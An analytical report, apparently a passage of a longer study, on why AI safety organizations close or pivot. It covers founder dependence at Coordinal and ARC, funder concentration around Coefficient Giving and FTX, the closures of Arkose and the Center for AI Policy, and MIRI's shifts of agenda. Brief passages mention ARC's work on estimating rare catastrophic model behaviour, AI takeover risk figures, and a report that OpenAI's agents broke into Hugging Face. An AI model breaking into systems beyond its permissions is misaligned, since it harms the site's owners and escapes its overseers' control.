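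Having a second founder is the usual protection against founder dependence, but Coordinal lost its second founder twice. The remaining founder now thinks the standard advice to find a cofounder is partly a way to reduce funders' risk. But working alone was also hard, because the founder was building an organization, doing the research engineering and running the cloud infrastructure, which the postmortem counts as three jobs, while also raising money.

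Early in 2026 the founder made a last attempt to win over funders. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks for AI agents, the system nearly tripled its average score in a month, using about $30,000 of computing. A demonstration went worse, because the friend who tried the product could not work out how to use it. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) considered funding a one-year budget of $1 million but declined in April, citing too little research experience. The objection was presumably to the founder's own record, since hardly anyone else was left at the organization.

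Founder dependence only partly explains what happened to Coordinal. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, soon offered much of what the company had built, and newer models matched its benchmark results. A company with stable leadership and more money might also have fallen behind. The founder also regrets hiding the work for too long in the belief that it was never ready.

The founder describes Coordinal as hibernating. The code and the investor's contract still exist, and the founder may return to the project. For now it has closed, and it resembles what Searing calls a zombie.

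### The Alignment Research Center without its founder

ARC, by contrast, survived its founder's departure. Christiano, who had led a team at OpenAI, founded ARC in 2021 to study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In April 2024 he moved to the new US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST. NIST (2024) credited him with starting a project to test advanced AI models. By then, that project had left ARC and become the nonprofit METR.

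Jacob Hilton took over as ARC's executive director. He has a doctorate in set theory and had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method Christiano helped create, according to *Jacob Hilton*, a profile from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. In October 2024 he published an overview for ARC that presented its projects as parts of a single research vision.

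ARC then narrowed its goal in 2025. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains the new one with an example. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model will do something catastrophic. The obvious method is to run the model on random inputs and count, but if the true rate is 1 in 10¹⁸, the developer will need roughly 10¹⁸ runs. Now suppose that studying the model's internals shows that a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million:

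10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

The developer can estimate each event separately with about a million runs, or three million in all. ARC wants algorithms that can use explanations of this kind to predict a network's behaviour at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computing. Most of these explanations would be far too complicated for a person to follow.

This was more a refinement of the founder's agenda than a pivot. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, wrote in 2026 that the new goal grew out of much older work there on heuristic estimates. He also wrote that the idea that any surprising behaviour in a network must have a structural explanation was among the oldest parts of the agenda. Christiano later set out ARC's plan himself, and it rested on the same idea.

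The work seems to have gone well. One researcher wrote in *Competing with sampling* that ARC was making faster progress in 2025 than at any time since 2022, a period that includes Christiano's last two years in charge. The researcher works at ARC and the post also advertises jobs, but a visitor had a good impression too. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), by a physicist who spent two weeks there, compares ARC to an academic computer science lab, with regular meetings, papers and talks.

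Other parts of the agenda moved more slowly. Winer reported that ARC had mostly set aside a proposed method for detecting when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, and that nobody there seemed able to explain how it would work. ARC had also spent little time on what goals its methods should give a model. Winer attributed this partly to a shortage of people who understand both ARC's methods and the wider field, as a founder is likely to. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, part of a critique by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, concedes that in 2025 ARC had no clear view of how to find the explanations, one of its central problems, but adds that the plan has since become much more concrete.

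Christiano never entirely left. One research post ARC published during his absence lists him among the people who did the work. He returned as executive director in August 2026, after ARC had gone about 28 months without its founder in charge, and Hilton stayed on as vice president of research.

ARC has operated without Christiano for long enough to show that it could manage without him day to day and set itself a sensible new goal. This is weaker evidence that it could maintain its funding and reputation without him, because he left on good terms and funders could still ask him about ARC. Several organizations now also benefit from his reputation. He still works one day a week for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the institute he joined in 2024, and he has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI.

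### What happens when a leading scientist dies

It is hard to measure a founder's importance from cases like these, because founders choose when to leave. A founder may leave because the work is going badly or because it is going well enough to hand over. This problem does not arise with sudden deaths, which nobody chooses or foresees.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active in research. They identified 5,267 pairs of a star and a surviving coauthor on a medical school faculty, and compared changes in these coauthors' output with changes in the output of similar coauthors of stars who had not died. They gave more weight to papers in more highly cited journals.

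After the star's death, the coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The fall became statistically significant only three to four years later, perhaps because the star's last ideas took time to run out. Output fell more, by 12.2 percent, among coauthors who worked on the topics closest to the star's own.

Azoulay and colleagues also tested whether coauthors had lost access to money. Coauthors whose star had ties to the panels that award federal medical grants did no worse than the rest. Output fell further when the star's work had many citations, but not when the star had unusually large grants. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors' main loss was the star's ideas. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* found that sudden deaths did not change how the survivors' collaboration networks developed.

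The later paper *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that the deaths of active scientists benefited their field as a whole. It examined 452 scientists who died while still active, using a computer program to group papers by content into narrow subfields. It then compared 3,076 subfields in which the dead scientists had worked with 31,142 in which similar, living scientists worked.

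After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield, but other scientists published markedly more. The collaborators had accounted for only about 11 percent of the papers, so the subfield grew relative to those whose star had lived. The newcomers came mostly from other fields, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used grants or journals to keep rivals out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the stars. But fewer newcomers arrived where the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

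These results only partly carry over to AI safety. The 2019 study warns against applying its results to fields with a different structure. The coauthors in the earlier study had university jobs and mostly worked in other laboratories, whereas a founder's staff may lose their salaries. That study also left out the star's current students and junior researchers, whose position is most like that of a founder's staff. For an organization, 5 to 8 percent is therefore probably an underestimate.

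The funding result is the least likely to apply to AI safety groups. Panels of scientists award most American medical grants, but a small safety group may depend on a few funders who know its founder personally. The delay before losses appear probably does apply, since staff can keep developing a departed founder's ideas for some time. ARC's 28 months without Christiano are shorter than the three to four years before the coauthors' losses appeared.

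Research on business leaders is closer in one respect, because a chief executive controls staff and money. Economists have used leaders' deaths to study firms, and even whole countries, in much the same way. But a firm can have income from customers who have never met its founder, and owners with a financial reason to find a replacement. At a nonprofit, a board has to find the replacement, and it may consist of the founder's friends. Startups as small as Coordinal are more like nonprofits, because they have neither customers nor an active board.

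### Whether the risk is worth taking

Founder dependence is partly a side effect of following one person's judgement, which lets a group decide quickly and stay with an unfashionable idea long enough to learn whether it works. Christiano thinks that other safety researchers undervalue ARC's kind of work. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, and estimates that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent. A committee that had to agree on every project would probably choose work that was more likely to succeed.

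The problem with this argument is that the person judging the bet is also the one most committed to it. Christiano partly answers this by making the bet testable. He thinks that if ARC fails, there is a good chance it will know within six to twelve months. Coordinal's founder had no such test, and worked for more than a year before producing the benchmark results that might have impressed a funder.

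The damage also depends on what the organization does. If a group built around one research idea closes, its papers remain and its researchers can work elsewhere. The 2019 study suggests that newcomers may do better work once a dominant figure has gone. But when a service closes, the people who rely on it lose it immediately, so AI Safety Support arguably needed a successor more than ARC did.

An organization can reduce this risk and still keep a strong founder. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Malo Bourgon is chief executive and Nate Soares is president, while the co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky holds neither post. ARC's new chief of staff should take over much of the management and some of the fundraising. A founder's research direction and reputation are harder to replace by hiring. ARC has only five full-time researchers, including Christiano, who also holds one of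 its three board seats. But Hilton, another of the five, has already run ARC without Christiano, so a second departure by Christiano would probably be less dangerous than the first.

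## Dependence on one funder

A safety group can close because its main donor stops paying, even if its founder stays and it remains on good terms with its host. For many groups that donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It gives away money on behalf of wealthy people, and most of its funds come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

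### How concentrated the money is

In October 2026 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, published a map of the movement's funding that totaled $2.88 billion. Coefficient Giving accounted for about $2.03 billion of that, or 70 percent. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her earlier count of more than $1 billion to argue that public distrust of AI is manufactured.

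The $2.88 billion combines money that funders have already paid with money she projects they will pay, so a director can't use it to work out how much is available this year. Combining them may also distort each funder's share, because a foundation that announces its plans years ahead is counted with its future grants, while a donor who decides each December is counted only with past ones.

A second, lower estimate comes from Longterm Wiki's *Longtermist Funders*, a weak source because it is largely machine-written. It puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at $336 million, about 60 percent of external funding (presumably money from outside the AI companies). That total looks out of date, because *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter by Campos and Schiff, puts the running total at $330 million by 2023, and the wiki page lists about $50 million of spending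 for 2024 alone.

Both estimates could also be too high. Open Philanthropy has published a database of its grants, while some other funders list few of theirs, so counting public grants overstates its share. The evidence doesn't support a figure much more precise than "more than half."

The effective number of funders turns such shares into a single figure:

effective number = 1 ÷ Σs²

Here s is each funder's share of income, and Σ means that the squares are added up. Five equal funders give 5. If one funder supplies nearly everything, the result is close to 1, however many others send small sums. With shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent:

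1 ÷ (0.70² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.10²) = 1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9

An organization with those four funders is about as concentrated as one with two equal funders.

The result hardly depends on the smaller donors. With a main funder at 70 percent, the effective number of funders would be 1.7 if one donor gave the rest, and just over 2.0 if thousands of people gave it in tiny amounts. With a main funder at 60 percent, the range is 1.9 to 2.8. So the field has between 1.7 and 2.8 effective funders, depending mostly on which estimate of the main funder's share is right.

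An individual organization can depend more on one funder than the field as a whole does. The Future of Humanity Institute's early income was split 60, 20 and 20 percent, which is equivalent to having 2.3 equal-sized funders if its private donors count as one. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant, much of which was never spent, then brought that number much closer to 1.

### What additional funders are worth

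If an organization depends on one funder, who renews its grant each year with probability 0.9, its chance of lasting five years is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

Now suppose that three funders each provide a third of the budget, and each renews every year with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The organization can survive losing one funder and finds a replacement within the year, so it closes only if two or more leave in the same year. The chance that all three stay is 0.9³ = 0.729, and the chance that exactly one leaves is 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.243. The organization therefore has a 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972 chance of surviving one year and a 0.972⁵ ≈ 0.87 chance of surviving five.

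Much of that gain depends on the assumptions:

| Funders | Survives one year | Survives five years |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.900 | 0.59 |
| Three, independent; can lose one | 0.972 | 0.87 |
| Three, who decide alike half the time | 0.936 | 0.72 |
| Three, who always decide alike | 0.900 | 0.59 |
| Three, independent; cannot lose any | 0.729 | 0.21 |

Directors are most likely to overlook the case of an organization that spends all its income and can't shrink. It needs every funder to renew every year, so having three funders is far worse for it than having one. More funders help only if the organization has some slack, such as reserves or work it can postpone.

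Having several funders protects an organization only if they decide independently, and in a small field they often don't. They know each other, go to the same events and hear about the same applicants from the same people. The donor who might have rescued AI Safety Support held back because another fund had not yet answered the organization's application. A small funder can reasonably treat a refusal by Coefficient Giving as evidence against an applicant, since Coefficient employs more specialists. But if every small funder does this, applying to five funders gives an applicant only one real chance.

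Research on nonprofits in general only mildly supports diversifying income. Hung and Hager's 2019 meta-analysis of 40 studies found a small positive association between diversification and financial health. Financial health may partly cause diversification, because healthy organizations attract more kinds of income.

Studies of this type usually compute the same sum of squares as above, but over broad types of income such as donations, government grants and fees. A safety group funded by six foundations would count as undiversified, while one with a single donor and a government contract would count as diversified. The finding is therefore of little help with the choice most safety groups face, between one foundation and several.

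### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022 the field seemed to have a second large funder. In February the charitable foundation of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. In November FTX could not meet a rush of customer withdrawals, and on the 11th it filed for bankruptcy. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably fail to honor many of the grants it had promised.

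Groups that had hired people because they were promised grants lost that income at once. Those that had already been paid faced a slower problem called clawback, in which the managers of a bankrupt company sue to recover its past gifts. American law allows this for gifts the company made while insolvent in the two years before it failed, and sometimes for earlier ones. The Future Fund was nine months old, so every grant it had paid fell inside that window. Effective Ventures, the charity that later handled part of the Global Priorities Institute's funding, agreed to return about $26.8 million.

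A possible clawback shortens a group's runway even before anyone demands repayment. For example, a group with $1.2 million in free reserves that spends $100,000 a month has twelve months of runway. If $600,000 of those reserves came from FTX, a careful board will set that sum aside until the lawyers settle the matter, which cuts the runway to six months.

The collapse also affected the remaining funder, Open Philanthropy. It invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money, but paused most new commitments to work on long-term risks while it decided how much to raise its standard. The two funders had made their decisions separately and their wealth came from different businesses, but they weren't independent in the table's sense, because when one failed, its grantees applied to the other.

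Moskovitz later wrote that FTX's arrival had felt like the start of a field with several large donors, and that after FTX collapsed he became fixated on the lack of them.

### Good Ventures leaves some areas

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas, including some work on AI, and would not, by default, enter new ones in the near term. The areas it dropped together received less than 5 percent of its annual grants. They included the welfare of wild animals and of farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, and "digital minds", the study of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally.

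Five percent of a dominant funder's budget can be most of a small field's funding. The research nonprofit Rethink Priorities had relied on Good Ventures to fund much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals. Within a year of losing that funding, it had found another foundation to support its insect work through 2026. Its other animal projects had no secure funding, and its work on digital minds had raised some money but no long-term commitments.

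Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, the forum where much AI safety research first appears. Open Philanthropy stopped funding everything Lightcone did except the forum. According to Lightcone's head, Open Philanthropy later stopped funding the forum too.

Moskovitz gave reasons that had little to do with the quality of the grantees. He said each area used up his attention and reputation as well as his money, because he had to defend it to critics. He also worried that digital minds research would lead the public to think AI safety was about conscious machines rebelling. Many grantees were unhappy with this explanation, and some took the talk of limited capacity as a polite way of saying he didn't think their work was worth funding. He denied this and said he thought all of the areas were valuable in expectation.

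He also wrote that many of Open Philanthropy's own staff disagreed with him. A grantee of Coefficient Giving therefore depends on two decisions, one by the specialists who study its work and one by the couple who own the money. A good relationship with the specialists covers only half of the risk. If each side independently favors renewal with probability 0.95, the chance of renewal is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, the figure used for the single funder above.

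The head of Lightcone also complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged work on two schemes meant to bring in other donors. One was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. A commenter replied that Tallinn was already an independent donor, and that a scheme funded by Open Philanthropy would only have passed on Open Philanthropy's money by another route. The answer was that Lightcone had asked for running costs, not money to give away. Moskovitz agreed that having one funder made it harder to find others, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.

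### Safety money and AI share prices

By 2026 many people in the field expected new donors to solve the problem, because employees and founders of AI companies were about to become very rich. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. The projection covers giving to every cause and assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

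OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan concluded that if this kind of money increasingly comes from AI shares, outside scrutiny of AI companies will depend on how much those companies are worth. This is a fair worry about future grants, but it applies less to Redwood's present one, which Coefficient awarded before either company had gone public.

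In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One person he consulted passed on an estimate of 10 percent from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen also suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth in AI. The OpenAI Foundation holds a large stake in OpenAI, and other donors are employees of AI companies, so most of the donors who look separate are exposed to the same fall in the value of AI companies.

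In the earlier example, suppose, pessimistically, that a crash makes all three independent funders stop paying. A 10 percent chance of a crash over two years is about 5 percent a year, so the organization's chance of surviving each year falls from 0.972 to 0.92 (0.972 × 0.95). Its chance of surviving five years falls from 0.87 to 0.67, which removes most of the gain from the two extra funders. A real crash would probably do less damage, since foundations can sell shares beforehand and honor grants they have already promised.

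Another person Chen consulted suggested that a crash might not matter much, because money would be worth less in a world where AI had slowed down. That is partly right, since slower progress would leave more time for research. But AI companies could also lose their value while the technology keeps advancing, for example if lenders withdrew or cheaper competitors took their customers. Safety groups would then lose their income while having as much work to do as before.

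Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its offering was 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has not yet listed, but expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to its president, Greg Brockman (Kitson, 2026).

Anthropic listed during a steep fall in AI shares. Between 6 October and 20 November, the chipmaker Nvidia lost 47.5 percent of its value and the Nasdaq index lost 17.9 percent (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Anthropic's own shares ended their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*) but were below $83 five days after the listing (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). They then gained 10.98 percent on 27 November, their best day so far (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98%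 as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*). AI shares were still falling in early December.

The charitable sums at stake are huge compared with what safety groups spend. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* put the company's value at $1.5 trillion and reported that it had pledged 5 percent of its shares, while its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. At that value, the company's pledge alone is worth $75 billion, and a 10 percent move in the share price changes it by $7.5 billion, more than twice the total in Weiss-Blatt's map. Even after a severe crash, the pledge would be large if a reasonable part of it went to safety, but nobody has said how much will.

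Coefficient Giving has so far shown no sign of cutting back. On 30 November, during the sell-off, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced new funding for charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programs. Reid explained that Coefficient and Good Ventures were spending faster because they expected much more philanthropic money in the coming years. If that money doesn't arrive, Coefficient will already have promised billions to global health and might have to cut safety grants.

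Coefficient also owns AI shares itself. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) describes a plan to give the proceeds to the foundation, which distributes bed nets. A fall in the value of those shares would therefore reduce funding for bed nets, not for safety groups.

### Arkose

Two small organizations closed in 2025 because they could not raise money. One was Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to draw experienced machine learning researchers into AI safety. Its staff emailed people with papers accepted at the main conferences and offered to talk with them about the field. They spoke to 311 professionals between December 2023 and June 2025.

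Arkose reported that 78 percent of those people said the first call had sped up their involvement in AI safety, but the figure covers only the 52 percent who gave feedback right after the call. If the call made no difference to the rest, the true proportion is 0.52 × 0.78, or about 41 percent, which would still be impressive for one conversation. A funder would also want to know whether these people went on to change jobs or publish safety research, and one reader asked about this when the closure was announced.

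Arkose had applied to every major funder interested in this kind of work and to several minor ones. Most gave little or no feedback, so its staff could only guess at their objections. They wondered if funders feared that a clumsy approach would put senior researchers off. They decided to close instead of redesigning the program without knowing what funders wanted changed.

This report counts Arkose as a closure with no pivot before it. The closure was arguably honorable, since a redesign aimed only at winning grants is a common route to mission drift. The case also shows how hard it is to tell whether funders refused independently. Several may have examined Arkose separately and found the same weakness, or one may have had doubts that the others adopted. Arkose needed to know which had happened to decide whether to correct a flaw or persuade the funder who first had doubts.

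### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, tried to persuade Congress to pass strong laws against catastrophic AI risks. Its model bill would have required licenses and independent audits for the most powerful systems. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and got safety amendments into three draft bills. The center shut down after its executive director, Green-Lowe, appealed publicly for donations in 2025. He wrote that traditional donors had declined to keep it going and that it would have to close if it did not find money within 30 days.

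Former staff have argued that the center closed because funders wrongly favor research over advocacy. Parts of that argument are stronger than others.

Advocacy clearly received little money at the time. A former employee went through public grant lists and found less than 2 percent going to direct advocacy. Allowing for unlisted grants, the employee put the share between 1 and 15 percent, and someone familiar with the field's funding gave 2.5 percent as a best guess. Staff also estimated that AI policy had at least three researchers for every advocate. These rough estimates come from people with a stake in the answer and leave out broader kinds of persuasion such as public education, but the share would be small even if it were four times as high.

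Money for AI safety no longer goes almost entirely to research. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported in October that political action committees, which raise money to influence elections, had become a major source of funds on the safety side. Their best-known opponent, which had started with more than $100 million, reported no new donations for the latest quarter. Election spending doesn't replace groups that work with congressional aides on the wording of bills.

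It is much harder to judge whether advocacy would have done more good than research. The case for advocacy is that ideas don't reach lawmakers without help, and the center estimated that an average congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. But advocacy can backfire in ways that research seldom does, by tying a cause to one party or helping to pass a bad law that stays in force for decades. The center's defenders answer that AI was going to become a partisan issue anyway, and that the center worked with both parties. Its former employee admits that nobody really knows what the center achieved, and found little good evidence on whether this kind of lobbying works.

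Even if advocacy was neglected, funders may have had good reasons to hold back. Part of the imbalance comes from tax law. American donors can't deduct gifts to groups whose main activity is lobbying, and many foundations and donor funds can't give to them at all. Former staff point out that the major funders employ about four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. That could well bias them towards research, though a funder that had decided on other grounds to support research would also hire researchers.

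There is little evidence of a financial motive, which some outsiders suspected because Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave substantial grants to another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the center's main backer, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also funds groups that want to halt AI development.

The weakest part of the argument is the inference that a general bias caused this closure. People who knew the funders told the former employee that the center's own mistakes were the main obstacle. It had hired too fast, put people in jobs that did not suit them, lacked technical expertise and had no agreed strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. The employee later gave this explanation more weight. Other advocacy groups were also raising money from some of the same funders in the same period.

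The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the center more than once and was clearly willing to fund advocacy, yet the center could not raise enough to continue. Doubts about the center explain this better than a dislike of advocacy does. The fund may also have been short of money that year or expected others to share the cost.

The center's defenders still have one good argument. The groups that kept their funding mostly promoted modest measures, while the center spoke openly about catastrophe and asked for licensing. Funders may have been comfortable with advocacy in general but nervous about that kind. Moskovitz has said that his political giving made him anxious about retaliation, and public attacks like the one by Sacks give a prominent donor reason to avoid the boldest groups. One closure isn't enough to separate this explanation from the center's mistakes, though there is more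 direct evidence for the mistakes.

### The case for a large main funder

A dominant funder supplies money that a field might otherwise lack. If four funders provide 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent of a field's income and the largest leaves, the effective number of funders rises from 1.9 to 3, even though the field has lost 70 percent of its money. The measure reflects only how evenly income is spread, so it can improve when the field is worse off.

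Campos and Schiff think Open Philanthropy's money had an enormous effect on AI safety. The money paid for training courses, conferences, fellowships and academic research, kept older organizations such as MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute going, and made many new ones possible. Few other donors were interested when Open Philanthropy began its AI program in 2016.

A main funder can also pay for expertise. Campos and Schiff point out that early grantmakers had to choose people for a field that had no degrees, established university programs or track records. A donor who gives $50,000 a year can't properly study whom to fund, while a foundation that gives tens of millions can employ people to do so full time. It can notice when two groups are doing the same work, and it can make one large grant for several years where ten small donors would each want an application and a report. Even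 a small grant can take a lot of administration, as did the one at Oxford that took 308 emails.

The drawback is that the funder's mistakes affect the whole field. In OpenAI's early years, Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI speed up the race that safety researchers fear. Defenders say OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's attention to safety. Campos and Schiff use the dispute to show how hard it is to learn from results in this field. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, and the disasters the field wants to prevent have not occurred.

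The difficulty of telling whether past grants worked is a stronger argument for having several funders than the protection they give an organization if one withdraws. Expertise improves with feedback, so a funder without it has less of an advantage over others than its staff and budget suggest. If funders disagree, some of the field's money will probably go to ideas that the main funder wrongly rejects.

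A main funder can make its refusals less damaging by explaining them, even though it can't create a rival for itself. Arkose closed without learning why so many funders had said no, and AI Safety Support lost a willing donor because of another fund's unexplained delay. In both cases, a funder could have said in one sentence, with almost no effort, whether the problem was the applicant or the budget, and everyone else would have known how much weight to give the refusal.

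## Announced changes of agenda

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has changed its main line of work five times since 2000 and still operates. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research, so it appears as closed in the list of technical safety organizations.

### From hastening AI to halting it

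Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided the money, and called it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to a January 2024 strategy update by MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, the founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible because they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then looked into how to make such a system friendly and decided that the assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute stopped trying to speed up AI and turned to the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It moved to Silicon Valley in 2005.

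Whether this was a pivot depends on how broadly one defines the mission. If the mission was to build superhuman AI quickly, the institute openly adopted the opposite mission, and the Singularity Institute of 2004 was a new organization under an old name. Bourgon defines the mission more broadly, as making the long-term future go well. On that reading, this change and every later one were pivots, though a mission that broad excludes very little. The institute has also reworded its mission for donors. MIRI (2018) called itself "a math/CS research nonprofit" that wanted to maximize the humanitarian benefit of smarter-than-human AI. By the end of 2024, it described its mission as addressing the most serious hazards of such AI.

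From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly built communities. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and encouraged a movement of people who wanted to reason better, hoping that some of them would work on risks to humanity's survival. In December 2012 it sold its name, its web domain and the conference, and a month later it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its leaders had decided to do research themselves. One reader later wondered how influential the institute would have been as an advocate if it had kept the Summit.

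The research that began in 2013, called Agent Foundations, was mathematical. Its premise was that nobody could make a powerful AI system safe without a clearer theory of what an agent is, how it reasons about a world that contains it, and when it can trust another agent. Abram Demski, in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), describes one such problem. An AI system that builds a more capable successor can't predict in detail what the successor will do, so it has to rely on general principles, such as knowing the successor's goals. Demski wants to find the conditions under which safety properties carry over from each system to its successor.

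In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort to new research directions that needed much more engineering. It kept most of this work private because it feared that publishing would help others build dangerous systems sooner. Donors were willing to fund research they would not see, and MIRI (2017) reported that its fundraiser that year had passed its third and final target. The staff was at its largest in 2020, when spending reached $7.7 million.

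In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led the institute, wrote that the research push had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main effort. One employee later called a push from around that time the right bet, though it produced essentially nothing. Secrecy may have contributed to the lack of results. Demski found secret research slower because it got so little feedback, and never fully learned what was supposed to happen if the institute found something good enough.

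Soares did not name a successor program in his announcement. For the next two years the institute looked for better plans, supported its older research on a small scale and published its reasons for pessimism.

### The argument for the 2024 pivot

Bourgon's case for policy and communications rests on several premises, and critics have attacked nearly all of them.

MIRI's new agenda starts from the claim that AI able to outthink people may be only a few years away. In a fall 2023 poll, most of MIRI's researchers estimated when artificial general intelligence would arrive, using a forecasting site's definition. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one researcher answering 52. The claim has held up well. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) cites agents that complete hours-long programming tasks and a model with the hacking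 ability of a nation state.

Bourgon next argues that alignment research will very probably not succeed in that time, because progress, including at MIRI, has been small compared with what the problem requires, and most of the field seems to be working on something other than the core difficulties. One reader replied that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever developed an original approach, many of them with similar assumptions, so their failure showed little about what others might find. The reader compared them to the nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades looking for the ether, seemingly without progress, before special relativity suddenly arrived.

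Another, newer objection is that AI can speed up alignment research. Resolution, a new nonprofit that plans to automate much of this research, argues that the strongest models can now make real progress on theory. If so, a few more years might produce far more research than they would have before. But the same models also speed up the work of making AI more capable. Jeremy Gillen, who does alignment theory at Resolution, still thinks that work to delay superintelligence generally deserves priority over technical safety research. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, he adds that the theory is unlikely to be of much use if superintelligence arrives soon. His agreement with MIRI about the research's prospects supports this premise, since he chose to continue the research.

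The third premise, and the one people outside MIRI share least, is that building such AI without solving alignment would very likely cause human extinction. A reviewer of the institute's 2025 book complained that Yudkowsky had formed his views when AI researchers wrote their systems by hand, and had reached the same conclusion about neural networks trained on human writing. A MIRI employee answered that the argument had never depended on the type of system, only on how capable it was and how precisely anyone could set its goals. The premise matters to the pivot because research that only partly reduces the harm is much more worth funding if the harm would be serious but survivable than if the only outcomes are success and extinction.

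MIRI also argued that governments might agree to stop AI development, an idea it had considered hopeless until it changed its mind in 2023. Yudkowsky's article in TIME calling for an international shutdown was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a Senate forum where the majority leader began by asking the guests how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

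All of that shows interest but falls short of a treaty. MIRI staff member Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote to the strategy update and did not expect much regulation within one to three years. Almost three years later, governments have not agreed to a halt. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, who supports a treaty, told a public forum that the Senate had held no serious discussion of the threat. However, Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development, which few people would have expected from a leading AI company in 2023.

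Bourgon did not claim that the policy work would probably succeed, only that every other plan looked worse. But the likeliest plan is not always the one where an organization does the most good. Suppose research has a 1 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe and a halt has a 5 percent chance. If MIRI's departure from research lowers the first figure to 0.8 percent, and its campaign raises the second to 5.1 percent, the pivot loses:

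(5.1 − 5.0) − (1.0 − 0.8) = −0.1 percentage points

If the campaign raises the chance of a halt to 5.5 percent instead, the pivot gains 0.3 points. These invented numbers illustrate that the argument depends on a premise about MIRI's own influence. Thiergart dissented on this point, and thought that MIRI had a greater advantage in research in the medium to long term, and that officials and AI companies lacked well-grounded technical arguments more than public appeals. MIRI replies that few scientists tell policymakers candidly how bad the situation is, so it also has a large share of that small effort.

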